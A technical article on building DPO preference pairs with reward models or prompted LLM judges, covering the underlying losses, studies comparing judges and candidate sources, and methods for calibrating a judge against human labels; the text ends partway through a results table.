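# Using a reward model to rank preference pairs for DPO when people cannot label them

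## What the method is and when it is used

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of outputs. Each training example contains a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected output, and training raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. In the original version of DPO, people label the outputs as chosen or rejected. When people cannot label enough pairs, developers can use a reward model instead. The reward model scores several candidate outputs for each prompt, and developers use the scores to select the chosen and rejected outputs.

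The model being trained is called the *policy*. DPO measures how much the policy changes by comparing it with the *reference model*, a frozen copy made before training. A *reward model* takes a prompt and an output and returns a number that estimates how much people would like the output. It is trained on preference labels collected earlier. Some teams instead give a general-purpose language model grading instructions. *Judge* means either kind of model.

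### From scores to a training loss

Reward models and DPO share an assumption about preferences that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model every output has a hidden score *r*, and the probability that output A beats output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

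The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. To train a reward model, developers collect human comparisons and adjust the model until its scores make those comparisons likely. For a pair with chosen output $y_c$ and rejected output $y_r$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_c) - r(y_r)\big)$$

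which shrinks as the chosen output's lead grows.

The older way to use such scores is reinforcement learning. The policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy toward outputs that score well. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the policy would drift into kinds of text on which the reward model is no longer accurate. The objective is therefore the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over outputs the policy generates, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, and it is zero when the two models agree. A larger β makes the penalty stronger.

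Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built their method on the exact solution to this problem. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each output, multiplies it by exp(*r*/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solved for the reward, the same equation makes *r* equal to β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, plus a constant that is the same for every output to a given prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, the constant cancels. Substituting the result into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

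$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right)$$

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. Each of the two terms is the policy's *implicit reward* for an output, and their difference is the *implicit reward gap* (many papers call it the margin). The gradient pushes the chosen output's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. Its size depends on a weight, σ(−gap), which is large when the rejected output has the higher implicit reward and shrinks as the gap grows in favor of the chosen one.

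Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the gap is zero, the loss is 0.693 and the weight is 0.5. After some steps with β = 0.1, a common setting, the chosen output's log-probability might have risen by 2 nats (units of the natural logarithm, so the output has become about seven times as probable) and the rejected one's might have fallen by 3. The implicit rewards would then be 0.2 and −0.3, the gap 0.5, the loss 0.474 and the weight 0.378. A fall of 1 nat for the chosen output and 6 for the rejected one would give the same gap, loss and weight. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how DPO often lowers both probabilities, the rejected one further.

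The DPO loss does not take into account how much higher the chosen output scored. Suppose a reward model scores one pair 9 against 3 and another 7.1 against 7.0. If the scores are accurate, a person would agree with the first ordering with probability 0.998 and with the second with probability 0.525. Yet both pairs start with a weight of 0.5, and at β = 0.1 the weight of each falls to 0.05 only once its two log-probabilities have moved about 29 nats apart. Lambert counts this equal treatment among DPO's weaknesses and lists variants of the loss that account for the size of the preference. A team using the standard loss can still leave near-tied pairs out of the dataset.

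### The procedure and the cases that call for it

Developers pick prompts, often from the data of an earlier round of supervised fine-tuning. The policy or another model generates several outputs for each prompt, and the judge scores them all. The developers pair two outputs per prompt, typically the highest and lowest scorers, and discard pairs whose score gap is below a threshold. They then train the policy on the remaining pairs with DPO. Finally, they evaluate the new policy using something other than the judge's score, and may start another round with it.

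Outputs are *on-policy* if the model being trained generated them and *off-policy* if another model did. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) takes this distinction from reinforcement learning. It is separate from whether training is online, gathering new outputs as it goes, or offline, using a finished dataset. An offline dataset can start on-policy if the model generates all the candidates before training, but they become less on-policy as training changes the model.

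The most obvious reason human labels become impractical is volume. *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) generated 64 outputs for each of 20,000 prompts, or 1.28 million outputs per language, which few annotation budgets would cover. Even at modest volume, a team that trains in rounds needs labels on new outputs after each round and has to wait for annotators every time. People can hardly judge some kinds of output, such as pieces of music or written descriptions of a neural network's internal activations. Suitable annotators can also be scarce, as they were for *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which collected no human preference labels for lack of resources.

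Even when people cannot label the preference pairs, the reward model that ranks them has usually been trained on human labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a series of reward models, annotators labelled a "gold" set under a strict protocol, and language models added "silver" labels conditioned on the human ones. This stage produced about a million pairs. A second stage selected more data without further human work, partly using a reward model trained only on verified human labels. Zhang and colleagues used a Skywork reward model whose preference training data was all in English to rank outputs in six other European languages, including Danish and Italian, so judgements about English text influenced how a model wrote in those languages.

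The procedure avoids the need for new human labels by reusing old ones, which people gave to other outputs, often for other purposes. Any errors or gaps in those labels carry over. The procedure also still depends on human comparisons, and *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) describes the expense of gathering them as the main bottleneck in training good reward models.

### Origin and present use

The idea dates from 2023, the year DPO was published. Rafailov and colleagues had expected people to label pairs sampled from the reference model, or developers to reuse public preference datasets. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, objected that such datasets contain outputs from a mixture of other models, whereas estimating the best policy requires pairs drawn from that policy. Their method, RSO, adds a reward model between the human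 comparisons and the policy training. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on human comparisons to pick the better of two outputs. On held-out comparisons, it agreed with people 73% of the time for summaries and 70% for dialogue.

A much smaller policy of 770 million parameters then generated 64 candidates per prompt, and a random filter kept eight of them. The filter accepts a candidate with probability exp((*r* − *r*_max)/β), where *r* is the candidate's score and *r*_max is the best score still in the pool. β was 0.5, so a candidate half a point below the best had about a 37% chance of being accepted. The reward model labelled pairs drawn from these eight, and the policy trained on those labels.

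Human raters compared the RSO policy's outputs with those of two alternatives. On summaries of Reddit posts, they chose the RSO policy's output 48% of the time, against 21% for DPO trained directly on the human-labelled pairs. On dialogue, the figures were 31% and 15%. So a reward model's labels on new outputs can be more useful for training than the human labels it learned from.

However, raters chose summaries from the second alternative only 10% of the time, half as often as those from DPO on the human pairs. This alternative used the same reward model to label pairs that the policy had sampled without the filter, so candidate selection mattered as much as the labels did. Every automatic measure in the study, including a larger reward model and a prompted language model, had ranked it above DPO on the human pairs.

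By 2026, ranking preference pairs with a reward model had become an ordinary part of training a chat model. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) describes how the Chinese company Bilibili trained a 1.9-billion-parameter model, using a reward model only for tasks that suited it. For writing, the team took prompts from the supervised data, scored sampled responses with a reward model trained in-house, and used the scores to build pairs. People built and annotated the pairs by hand for constraints such as a required length.

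For safety, the team tried human-written refusals as chosen outputs but dropped them because the policy assigned such text low probability, and training toward it inflated the refusal rate and made the model lose other skills. Refusals the model generated itself under a suitable system prompt did not have these side effects. The three sources together yielded over 100,000 pairs, on which the policy trained for one epoch with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

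On an in-house benchmark of about 300 prompts, DPO improved writing and open-ended question answering, slightly improved instruction following, and barely changed knowledge and reasoning. The comparison covers the whole dataset, so the gains cannot be attributed to the reward-scored pairs alone, but they did occur in the areas where those pairs should have helped. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (October 2026) describes the same procedure with a prompted judge instead of a reward model. The policy generates four outputs per prompt, the language model gpt-oss-120b scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs form a pair if their scores differ by at least a set minimum.

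### Win rates on AlpacaEval 2

Most experiments on these choices report results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions meant to resemble what users ask a chatbot. The tested model and a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers and returns the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The *win rate* is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage, so GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself.

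The GPT-4 judge favors longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 22.9% when it was prompted to be concise and 64.3% when it was prompted to be detailed. To correct for this, they introduced the *length-controlled win rate*. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and compute the win rate from the remaining terms, which estimates what it would have been if the answers were equally long. With this adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same two prompts. Across models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on votes by human users, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The adjustment corrects only for length, so any other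 preference that the GPT-4 judge shares with a reward model will still inflate the win rate of a policy trained on that reward model.

### DPO and reinforcement learning with the same judge

A team with a reward model could also use it for reinforcement learning, and the reasons for choosing DPO instead are mostly practical. The reward model scores each candidate once, before training, so it doesn't take up memory or slow training. Developers can also compute the reference model's log-probabilities in advance, which according to Lambert halves peak memory use. Once the dataset is finished, people can read it, filter it and train on it again with other settings.

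Offline training can be much cheaper than online reinforcement learning. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) made a controlled comparison on school mathematics problems. With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, online reinforcement learning cost 46 times as much as the best offline methods and scored slightly lower. With 1.5 billion parameters, it scored higher, at 58.0% accuracy against about 49.8% for plain DPO. *OffSeeker* (2026), a research agent, was trained offline on about 21,000 scored pairs to avoid the cost of online training.

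In exchange, offline DPO discards the size of the score differences and never corrects the outputs that the policy starts to produce during training. To measure how much this hurts performance, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on real user prompts with the same reward model, Athene-RM-8B, and varied how often the policy generated new outputs. They also compared DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of outputs per prompt and reinforces each according to how far its score is above the group's average. They repeated the experiment on math problems, using an answer checker instead of the reward model.

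| Training | New outputs | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO | every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | every step | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | every step | 75.2% | 58.1% |

Offline DPO almost doubled the starting win rate but still finished far behind GRPO. Online DPO uses the same loss and did at least as well as GRPO, so the loss function does not explain the gap. Stale outputs are the more likely cause, because generating new ones every ten steps closed nearly all of the gap.

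The set-up probably explains part of the gap. The instruction-following runs used only 1,000 prompts, which took 32 steps to cover, so an offline run soon repeats pairs it has already trained on, while an online run keeps generating new ones. The online and semi-online policies also wrote longer and longer answers, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the reward model's bias towards length. This is a mild case of over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score rises more than quality does.

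Other comparisons give mixed results on whether offline training performs worse than online training. Zhang and colleagues, training for one epoch on a far larger set of prompts, found that online preference optimization did not improve on the offline version. In *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that verify code, DPO on outputs scored beforehand was competitive with online GRPO at the larger model sizes. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), however, GRPO consistently beat DPO when both used the same prompts and checking functions. Lambert, surveying the controlled studies, puts DPO "a hair behind" but still recommends that most practitioners start with it, since the data usually matter more than the algorithm.

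The usual compromise is to train offline, generate new candidates with the improved policy, score them, and train again. In the experiments in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), this iterative DPO consistently beat the single-pass version, but every round requires more generation and scoring.

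## Choosing the judge and measuring its errors

DPO trains on the judge's ordering even when it is wrong. If the judge puts the worse output first in a quarter of the pairs, those pairs train the policy to favor worse outputs, and the training loss doesn't show this. Developers therefore need to choose a judge that suits the task and know how often it errs on the outputs it will score.

### Kinds of judge

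Developers make a *classifier reward model* by replacing a language model's final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that returns a single number, and then training the model on preference pairs. The model processes each output once and generates no text, so scoring takes little compute for a model of its size.

A general-purpose language model can grade one output at a time. Its prompt contains the conversation, the output and a scale such as 0 to 9, and it replies with a digit. Developers can change the criteria by rewriting the prompt, without collecting any preference data. The scores are coarse, so many outputs tie. Developers can get finer scores by averaging several sampled grades or by weighting each digit by the probability the model assigns to it. With weighting, a model that puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 gives a score of 7.4.

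A pairwise grader reads two outputs together. It can express preferences that single scores cannot, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. But these graders tend to favor one position, so careful developers run each pair in both orders. Eight outputs form 28 pairs, which takes 56 calls, compared with eight for grading each output separately. With 64 outputs, the pairwise method takes 4,032 calls. A variant that needs fewer calls lists all the candidates in one query and requests a score for each.

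A task metric is a program that computes a score from the output, for instance by checking a length limit or running a test suite. It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same output the same score, but it measures only what someone has managed to program.

Some judges return a verdict without a score, so there is no score gap to use for filtering pairs. *Libra* (2025) used reward models to mark sampled answers to reasoning problems as correct or incorrect without seeing a reference answer, then paired an answer marked correct with one marked incorrect.

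Developers can also combine several judges by taking a weighted sum of their scores or by requiring the chosen output to win on all of them.

### A prompted grader against a top-ranked classifier

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges while keeping the rest of the pipeline fixed. The policy was Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. This model and 16 other open models generated the outputs. Each run trained the policy on 30,000 pairs for one epoch, using plain DPO with β = 0.1, and then tested it on six benchmarks covering chat, code, mathematics and instruction following.

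Two judges each scored four outputs per prompt. One was Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a classifier that led RewardBench at the time with a score of 94.3. RewardBench measures how often a judge scores the better of two outputs to a prompt higher. The other judge was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which was prompted to grade single outputs from 0 to 9 and ranked 40th on RewardBench with 84.0. The policy trained on the Llama labels did better on every benchmark than the one trained on the Skywork labels, by 1.4 points on average.

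Several of these benchmarks use a GPT-4 model as the judge, which may prefer the same kinds of answers as a prompted Llama model. Shared preferences cannot fully explain the Llama labels' advantage, because those labels also gave better results on the two benchmarks that mostly check answers against known solutions. He et al. suggest that a model trained to predict text judges overall quality better than a classifier does.

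The coarse scale may also have helped. When two outputs get the same whole-number grade, neither is chosen, so grading from 0 to 9 can remove near-ties that a classifier would have ordered on a difference of a few hundredths. This might also explain why a single grade, taken as the model's most probable answer, led to better policies than an average of five sampled grades (by 1.9 points) or a probability-weighted grade (by 1.4). Both alternatives produce fractional scores, which break ties. He and colleagues instead attribute the difference to noise from sampling.

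They also tried six grading prompts with the Llama judge. The simplest, which showed one output and asked for a score with no criteria, produced a policy that averaged 43.5 across five benchmarks, up from 34.0 before DPO. The five pairwise prompts gave averages between 40.3 and 41.8. Asking the judge to explain its comparison first raised the plain pairwise prompt's average by 0.3 points, and a general scoring guide lowered it by 0.2. The most elaborate prompt, which had the judge answer a checklist of questions written for each task before scoring, gave the lowest average, 40.3.

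In the main experiment, single-output grading led the best pairwise prompt by 1.7 points. The lead was 1.5 points when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did the grading and 0.7 points with prompts from a different dataset, UltraFeedback. He and colleagues do not report how much results vary between identical runs, so the smallest lead could be due to chance. Still, single-output grading came first all three times and uses the least compute, so there is little reason to use pairwise grading in this setting.

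The advantage over classifiers is less certain. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a similar test on UltraFeedback, in which a reward model and a prompted language model ranked the outputs differently for 10,000 prompts. DPO on the data selected by the reward model produced the better policy. The two studies used different models and data, and together they suggest the particular judge matters more than its type.

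### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Skywork's classifier led by ten points on RewardBench but was not the better judge for training. Part of the problem was that RewardBench had become too easy to be useful for comparing strong judges. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark built from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. The judge has to pick the one correct output among four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The same classifier scored 75.3 on this benchmark.

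Scores vary widely between tasks. The classifier scored 96.9 on safety but 37.5 on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Gemini 2.5 Pro, a prompted model, averaged 79.5 and scored 89.8 on mathematics. The benchmark's overall leader, a Skywork classifier with 8 billion parameters, scored 77.6 on mathematics. A team building pairs for one kind of task should look at the score for that task rather than the average.

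Malik and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlates strongly with its results in best-of-N sampling, where a model generates N outputs and the judge picks one to keep. This is encouraging for DPO, because the judge picks the chosen output of a preference pair in the same way. But to pick the rejected output, the judge must also rank the weak outputs, and a test with one right answer and three wrong ones does not measure how well it does that.

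Benchmark scores were less closely linked to results in reinforcement learning. If the reward model came from a different family of models than the policy, the trained policy could turn out much worse, however well the reward model scored on the benchmark. Such a mismatch does not seem to explain the AIR result. The policy and the prompted judge were both Llama models, while the classifier derived from Google's Gemma, but labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which belongs to a third family, gave an average of 43.4, almost the same as Llama's 43.5.

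Other experiments with reinforcement learning also show benchmark rank and model size to be weak guides:

- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares the ranking of reward models on three benchmarks of personal preferences with the ranking of the results they produce. A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical orders. On its own benchmark the correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. On the other two it was between 0.03 and 0.14.
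- In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), a reward model with 72 billion parameters raised the AlpacaEval score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 23.7 to 41.2, while one with 7 billion raised it to 48.6. The smaller model also did better on two other chat benchmarks, though the larger one was ahead on a test of following formats.

Testing a judge in a small training run is more informative, but a poor result can be misleading. *WildReward* (2026) used a reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Offline DPO on four outputs per prompt, sampled in advance, produced almost no improvement, but online DPO with the same reward model did improve performance. A team that tried only offline DPO might have rejected a useful judge. The paper recommends online DPO for testing reward models.

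Benchmarks are good enough to shortlist judges and rule out those that fail on the task. They are not enough to determine which of several strong judges will lead to the best policy, partly because no benchmark contains the policy's own outputs.

### Replacing a proprietary judge

In experiments run in 2024, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, 2026) changed the judge in a pipeline that trains over several rounds. The method, Direct Nash Optimization, aims for a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time. In theory, it scores each output by how often it would beat the current policy's outputs, which allows for circular preferences. Estimating those win rates takes too many comparisons, so the practical version uses ratings and DPO.

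Each of three rounds used a third of UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts. The policy generated five outputs per prompt, and GPT-4o added a sixth, the "gold" response, then rated all six from 0 to 6 in a single query. An output rated 5 or more could be the chosen response in a pair, with any output rated at least two points lower as the rejected one. A one-point gap was enough when the policy's output beat GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own outputs highly. DPO then trained the policy on the new pairs and some from earlier rounds, with β = 0.1.

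For the comparison, Tsai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the rater with a larger open-weight model from the policy's own family. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was the rater for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and Mistral Large 2 was the rater for Mistral 7B Instruct. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2 prompts. GPT-4o also judged the evaluation, so the figures are not comparable with the standard leaderboard.

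| Policy | Before training | GPT-4o as rater | Open-weight rater | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 45.3% | 40.1% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 18.4% | 16.3% | 82% |

The result depends on the opponent. Against the older GPT-4-0613, the open-weight rater kept only 45% of the gain for Llama but matched GPT-4o for Mistral. Mistral's win rate reached 16.4% after one round with the open-weight rater and rose no further, whereas with GPT-4o as rater it rose in every round.

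These shares probably understate how good the open-weight raters were, because GPT-4o judged the final comparison. A policy trained on GPT-4o's ratings may have learned GPT-4o's preferences as well as what makes an answer good. However, Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the gold responses in the open-weight runs, and they trained each configuration only once. Still, the experiment shows that the rating step can work without a proprietary model.

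It also shows what can go wrong when a judge rates a whole list at once. GPT-4o sometimes returned fewer scores than there were outputs or mixed up their numbering, and Mistral Large 2 was even less consistent. The pipeline discarded ratings it could not parse, which only reduced the amount of data. A fixed order is more harmful. The gold response always came last, so any bias for or against the last position affected every comparison between GPT-4o and the policy. Shuffling the list for each prompt would turn that bias into random noise.

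Batching kept the cost down. The full run took about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, roughly half for writing gold responses and half for rating. In each round, rating took about two hours with parallel calls, and training took six to eight hours on four GPUs.

### Combining several scores

For some outputs, no single judge covers everything that matters. *MR-FLOWDPO* (Ziv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a text-to-music model with three scores. An audio-text model measured how closely the music matched its description, and a predictor trained on human ratings scored production quality from 1 to 10. The third score, for musical coherence, measured how confidently a model that had learned musical patterns from recordings could assign each moment of a clip to one of those patterns.

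The chosen clip in each pair had to beat the rejected one on all three scores. Its lead had to be in the top 5% of differences in the data on one score and above the median difference on the other two. Production quality and rhythmic stability both improved less when the chosen clip didn't have to win on every score. Training on the text score alone made the rhythm less steady than it was before training.

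Ziv and colleagues also had people label 32,000 pairs, and then built another 32,000 by rule from the same pool of clips, so neither set had the advantage of newer outputs. A reward model had that advantage in an earlier study of summaries and dialogue, where its labels gave better policies than human labels did.

| Training pairs | Production quality | Enjoyment | Text match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.58 | 6.90 | 0.34 |
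| 32,000 labelled by people | 7.80 | 7.21 | 0.36 |
| 32,000 built from scores | 7.90 | 7.11 | 0.36 |
| 90,000 built from scores | 8.08 | 7.31 | 0.38 |

Equal numbers of human-labelled and automatic pairs gave about the same results, and tripling the number of automatic pairs gave the best result. But these results are all automatic scores, and two of them, production quality and text match, were also used to build the automatic pairs. On enjoyment, which was not used to build them, the model trained on human labels scored slightly higher when the number of pairs was equal. Listeners preferred the finished model to the starting model by a net 25 percentage points, but they did not compare it with the model trained on human labels. The study supports using automatic pairs where human labels are too expensive, but it does not show that they are as good.

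When a language model reads a text, it represents the text internally as lists of numbers called activations. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a second model, the inverter, to reconstruct the text from one such list. Nobody can tell by looking at the numbers whether a description of them is accurate, but the researchers knew which text had produced them, so they could score each reconstruction against that text.

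There were three rewards. For the *gist* reward, a language model read only the reconstruction and answered a question about the text's overall meaning, and a judge graded the answer against the original. The *detail* reward did the same with a question about a specific fact. The *anchor* reward was a task metric that compared the proper nouns and numbers in the two texts. If the original contains "Alice", "Paris" and "2024" and the reconstruction contains "Alice" and "London", the anchor reward is 0.4, because it penalizes both missing and invented names and numbers.

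The inverter generated eight reconstructions per text. The highest-scoring one became the chosen output and the lowest-scoring one the rejected output if their combined rewards, on a scale of 0 to 1, differed by more than 0.2 and the chosen output's anchor reward was at least as high as the rejected output's. Highly repetitive reconstructions could be used only as rejected outputs. The next table shows the effect of changing the reward in a single round of DPO.

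| Reward used to build pairs | Gist | Detail | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting inverter) | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 |
| Gist only | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.201 |
| Detail only | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.219 |
| Anchor only | 0.249 | 0.338 | 0.242 |
| 35% gist, 35% detail, 30% anchor | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.228 |

The gist reward improved detail more than the detail reward did, so the reward named after a quality is not always the best one for improving it. With both rewards, the reconstructions conveyed more of the meaning but got more names and numbers wrong, which lowered the anchor score. Adding the anchor reward limited this drop. BERTScore, another plausible metric, compares texts by their numerical representations in a language model. Using it as the reward left gist and detail slightly below their starting levels.

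Zhao and colleagues tested how the reward changes the dataset by selecting pairs from the same candidates with 14 different formulas. Raising the anchor weight from 20% to 30% left 97.8% of the pairs unchanged among texts that qualified under both formulas. Dropping detail from an equal mix of gist and detail left only 60.2% unchanged, and replacing that mix with the anchor reward left 14.2%. Developers can run this check before training, and here it suggests spending effort on choosing which signals to include and little on adjusting their weights.

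With a weighted sum, the chosen output may also be no better than the rejected one on one of the components. In the pairs from Wikipedia passages, the chosen reconstruction had the higher detail score only 61.8% of the time. The rule that Ziv and colleagues used for music prevents this but discards more pairs.

Scoring can take more compute than training when a judge has to answer questions about every candidate. Zhao and colleagues used 755 GPU-hours to generate and score reconstructions and 229 for DPO.

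### Measuring the judge on the policy's own outputs

A few hundred human labels are not enough to train on, but they are enough to show how far to trust a judge. Bradley-Terry training implies that agreement with people rises with the score gap along the sigmoid curve. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, cite a 2022 finding by Yuntao Bai and colleagues that preference models with 100 million to 10 billion parameters roughly followed this curve. A reward model may not follow it on outputs from a new policy, and a prompted grader has no reason to follow it at all. Developers can measure the actual relation as follows:

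1. Sample outputs from the policy on prompts from the training set, and score them with the judge exactly as in the real run.
2. Select a few hundred pairs spread evenly over the range of score gaps. A random selection would contain mostly small gaps.
3. Have people label each pair without seeing the scores, in random order. Give some pairs to two people, to find out how often people agree with each other.
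4. Group the pairs by score gap and compute how often the judge and the label agree in each group.
5. Fit the curve below to the individual pairs, and check that it passes close to the group averages.

$$P(\text{agreement}) = \sigma(k \cdot \text{gap})$$

The curve starts at 50% because equal scores give no basis for choosing between two responses. Its only unknown is the slope *k*. If *k* is 1, the scores follow the Bradley-Terry curve, and if it is smaller, the judge is overconfident.

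Suppose people agree with the judge on 62% of pairs with a gap of 1. Inverting the sigmoid gives a slope of *k* = ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49, about half the slope of 1 that Bradley-Terry training implies. For 85% agreement, *k* times the gap must equal ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, so the gap must be about 3.5. With a slope of 1, a gap of 1.7 would be enough.

| Score gap | Agreement with slope 1 | Agreement with slope 0.49 |
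|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 81% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% |

A team can use a gap of 3.5 as the threshold for keeping pairs if it has measured the slope precisely enough. With 100 labelled pairs, all at a gap of 1, the 95% confidence interval around 62% runs from about 52% to 72%, so the gap needed for 85% agreement could be from about 2 to more than 15. With 400 pairs, 100 at each gap in the table, the range for that gap narrows to between 3.0 and 4.4. Pairs with large gaps reduce the uncertainty in the slope the most, which is another reason to label pairs across a range of gaps.

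Sometimes filtering cannot make a judge accurate enough, whatever the threshold. Yang and colleagues tested a policy's own implicit reward as a judge after DPO training on 10,000 pairs, with a separate reward model standing in for human labellers. Accuracy was 54–55% on the pairs with the smallest gaps and only 61–63% on those with the largest. They also found that newly labelled pairs with small gaps were the most useful to train on, so a team with labels left over after calibration should use them on such pairs.

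The group averages can reveal problems that are not visible in a single slope. If agreement levels off below the curve, people may disagree with each other about such outputs, and the second labels from step 3 will show whether they do. If agreement falls at the largest gaps, some outputs are probably earning high scores for the wrong reason. Ziv and colleagues found that silence and noise scored highly on their coherence measure, so they added an upper limit on accepted scores. Developers should read or listen to the pairs with the largest gaps before trusting them, because any threshold on the gap keeps those pairs.

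Agreement can also differ between kinds of task, as scores on RewardBench 2 do, so a mixed dataset may need a separate slope for each kind. In iterative training, the slope may change between rounds as the policy's outputs change.

### When experts cannot judge either

For some tasks, no expert could reliably label even a few hundred pairs. Developers then need to construct pairs so that they know the correct order in advance.

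One way to build test cases with known answers is to start from the answer, as Zhao and colleagues did by taking activations from known texts. Another is to deliberately damage good outputs. For one part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues instructed models to insert subtle factual errors. For another, they altered the prompt slightly before generating an answer, which produced fluent text that missed the original request. If a judge often scores the damaged output higher, it is not reliable enough to rank real ones. The gap between outputs at which the judge becomes reliable gives a rough calibration, but probably an optimistic one, because deliberate errors can be easier to spot than those a policy makes on its own.

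When a program can check part of a task, it can also rank the responses on that part. Malik and colleagues added constraints to ordinary requests and used code to find which responses followed them. They then confirmed by hand that following the constraints had not made the responses worse in other ways.

Pairs of equally good outputs are useful too. RewardBench 2 includes questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and tests whether the judge separates right answers from wrong ones by more than it separates the right answers from each other. If a judge scores "red" two points above "green", a two-point gap can appear without any difference in quality, so a threshold on the gap should be higher than two points.

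Where developers cannot construct such pairs, they can compare several judges. Zhao and colleagues had five language models grade the same 2,000 answers, and the rankings from the three strongest correlated at 0.87 to 0.88. This agreement justified using the cheapest of the three, Qwen3-32B, but it is weaker evidence that the grades were right, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

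## Which models should produce the candidates

A judge can only rank the candidates that developers collect, so developers next decide which models should write them. The candidates can come from the policy itself, stronger models, weaker models, or a mixture.

The argument for using the policy's own outputs is that training then corrects mistakes the policy makes. Lowering the probability of a mistake it would never have made changes little about what it writes. Other models can help when the policy's own candidates are unlikely to include a good answer. If the policy solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, eight candidates will include a correct solution only about 8% of the time, and otherwise the judge ranks one wrong answer above another. A stronger model could supply the solution. A weaker model takes little compute to run and can supply the rejected answers, which only need to be worse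 than the chosen ones.

### Mixing the policy's outputs with others

He et al. tested mixtures of outputs from the policy and other models in the same pipeline they used to compare judges. For each prompt, they took four outputs from the policy and four from other open models, then built datasets that paired them in different ways, with four pairs per prompt. Every dataset had the same distribution of score gaps. The best dataset paired a single policy output with each of the four outside outputs and used the judge's scores to decide which output in each pair was chosen. It beat pairs made only from the policy's outputs by 2.56 points on average, and pairs made only from outside outputs by 1.38.

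Using only outputs from other models did about 1.2 points better than using only the policy's own, and output quality may be the reason. He and colleagues matched the datasets on score gaps but not on the scores themselves. The policy had only had supervised fine-tuning, so its best outputs were probably weaker than the other models'. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* also gives more weight to the quality of the chosen outputs than to whether they are on-policy.

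### When the source gives away the label

In the best mixture, the chosen output could come from either source. He and colleagues also built two datasets with the same half-and-half split, but in each of these the chosen output always came from one source. The first two benchmarks in the table test chat, and the third mostly checks answers against known solutions.

| Chosen output | Rejected output | ArenaHard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
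|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 13.8 | 12.50 | 24.3 | 16.87 |
| Either source | Either source | 34.7 | 27.98 | 25.5 | 29.39 |
| Policy | Other models | 27.6 | 22.01 | 20.5 | 23.37 |
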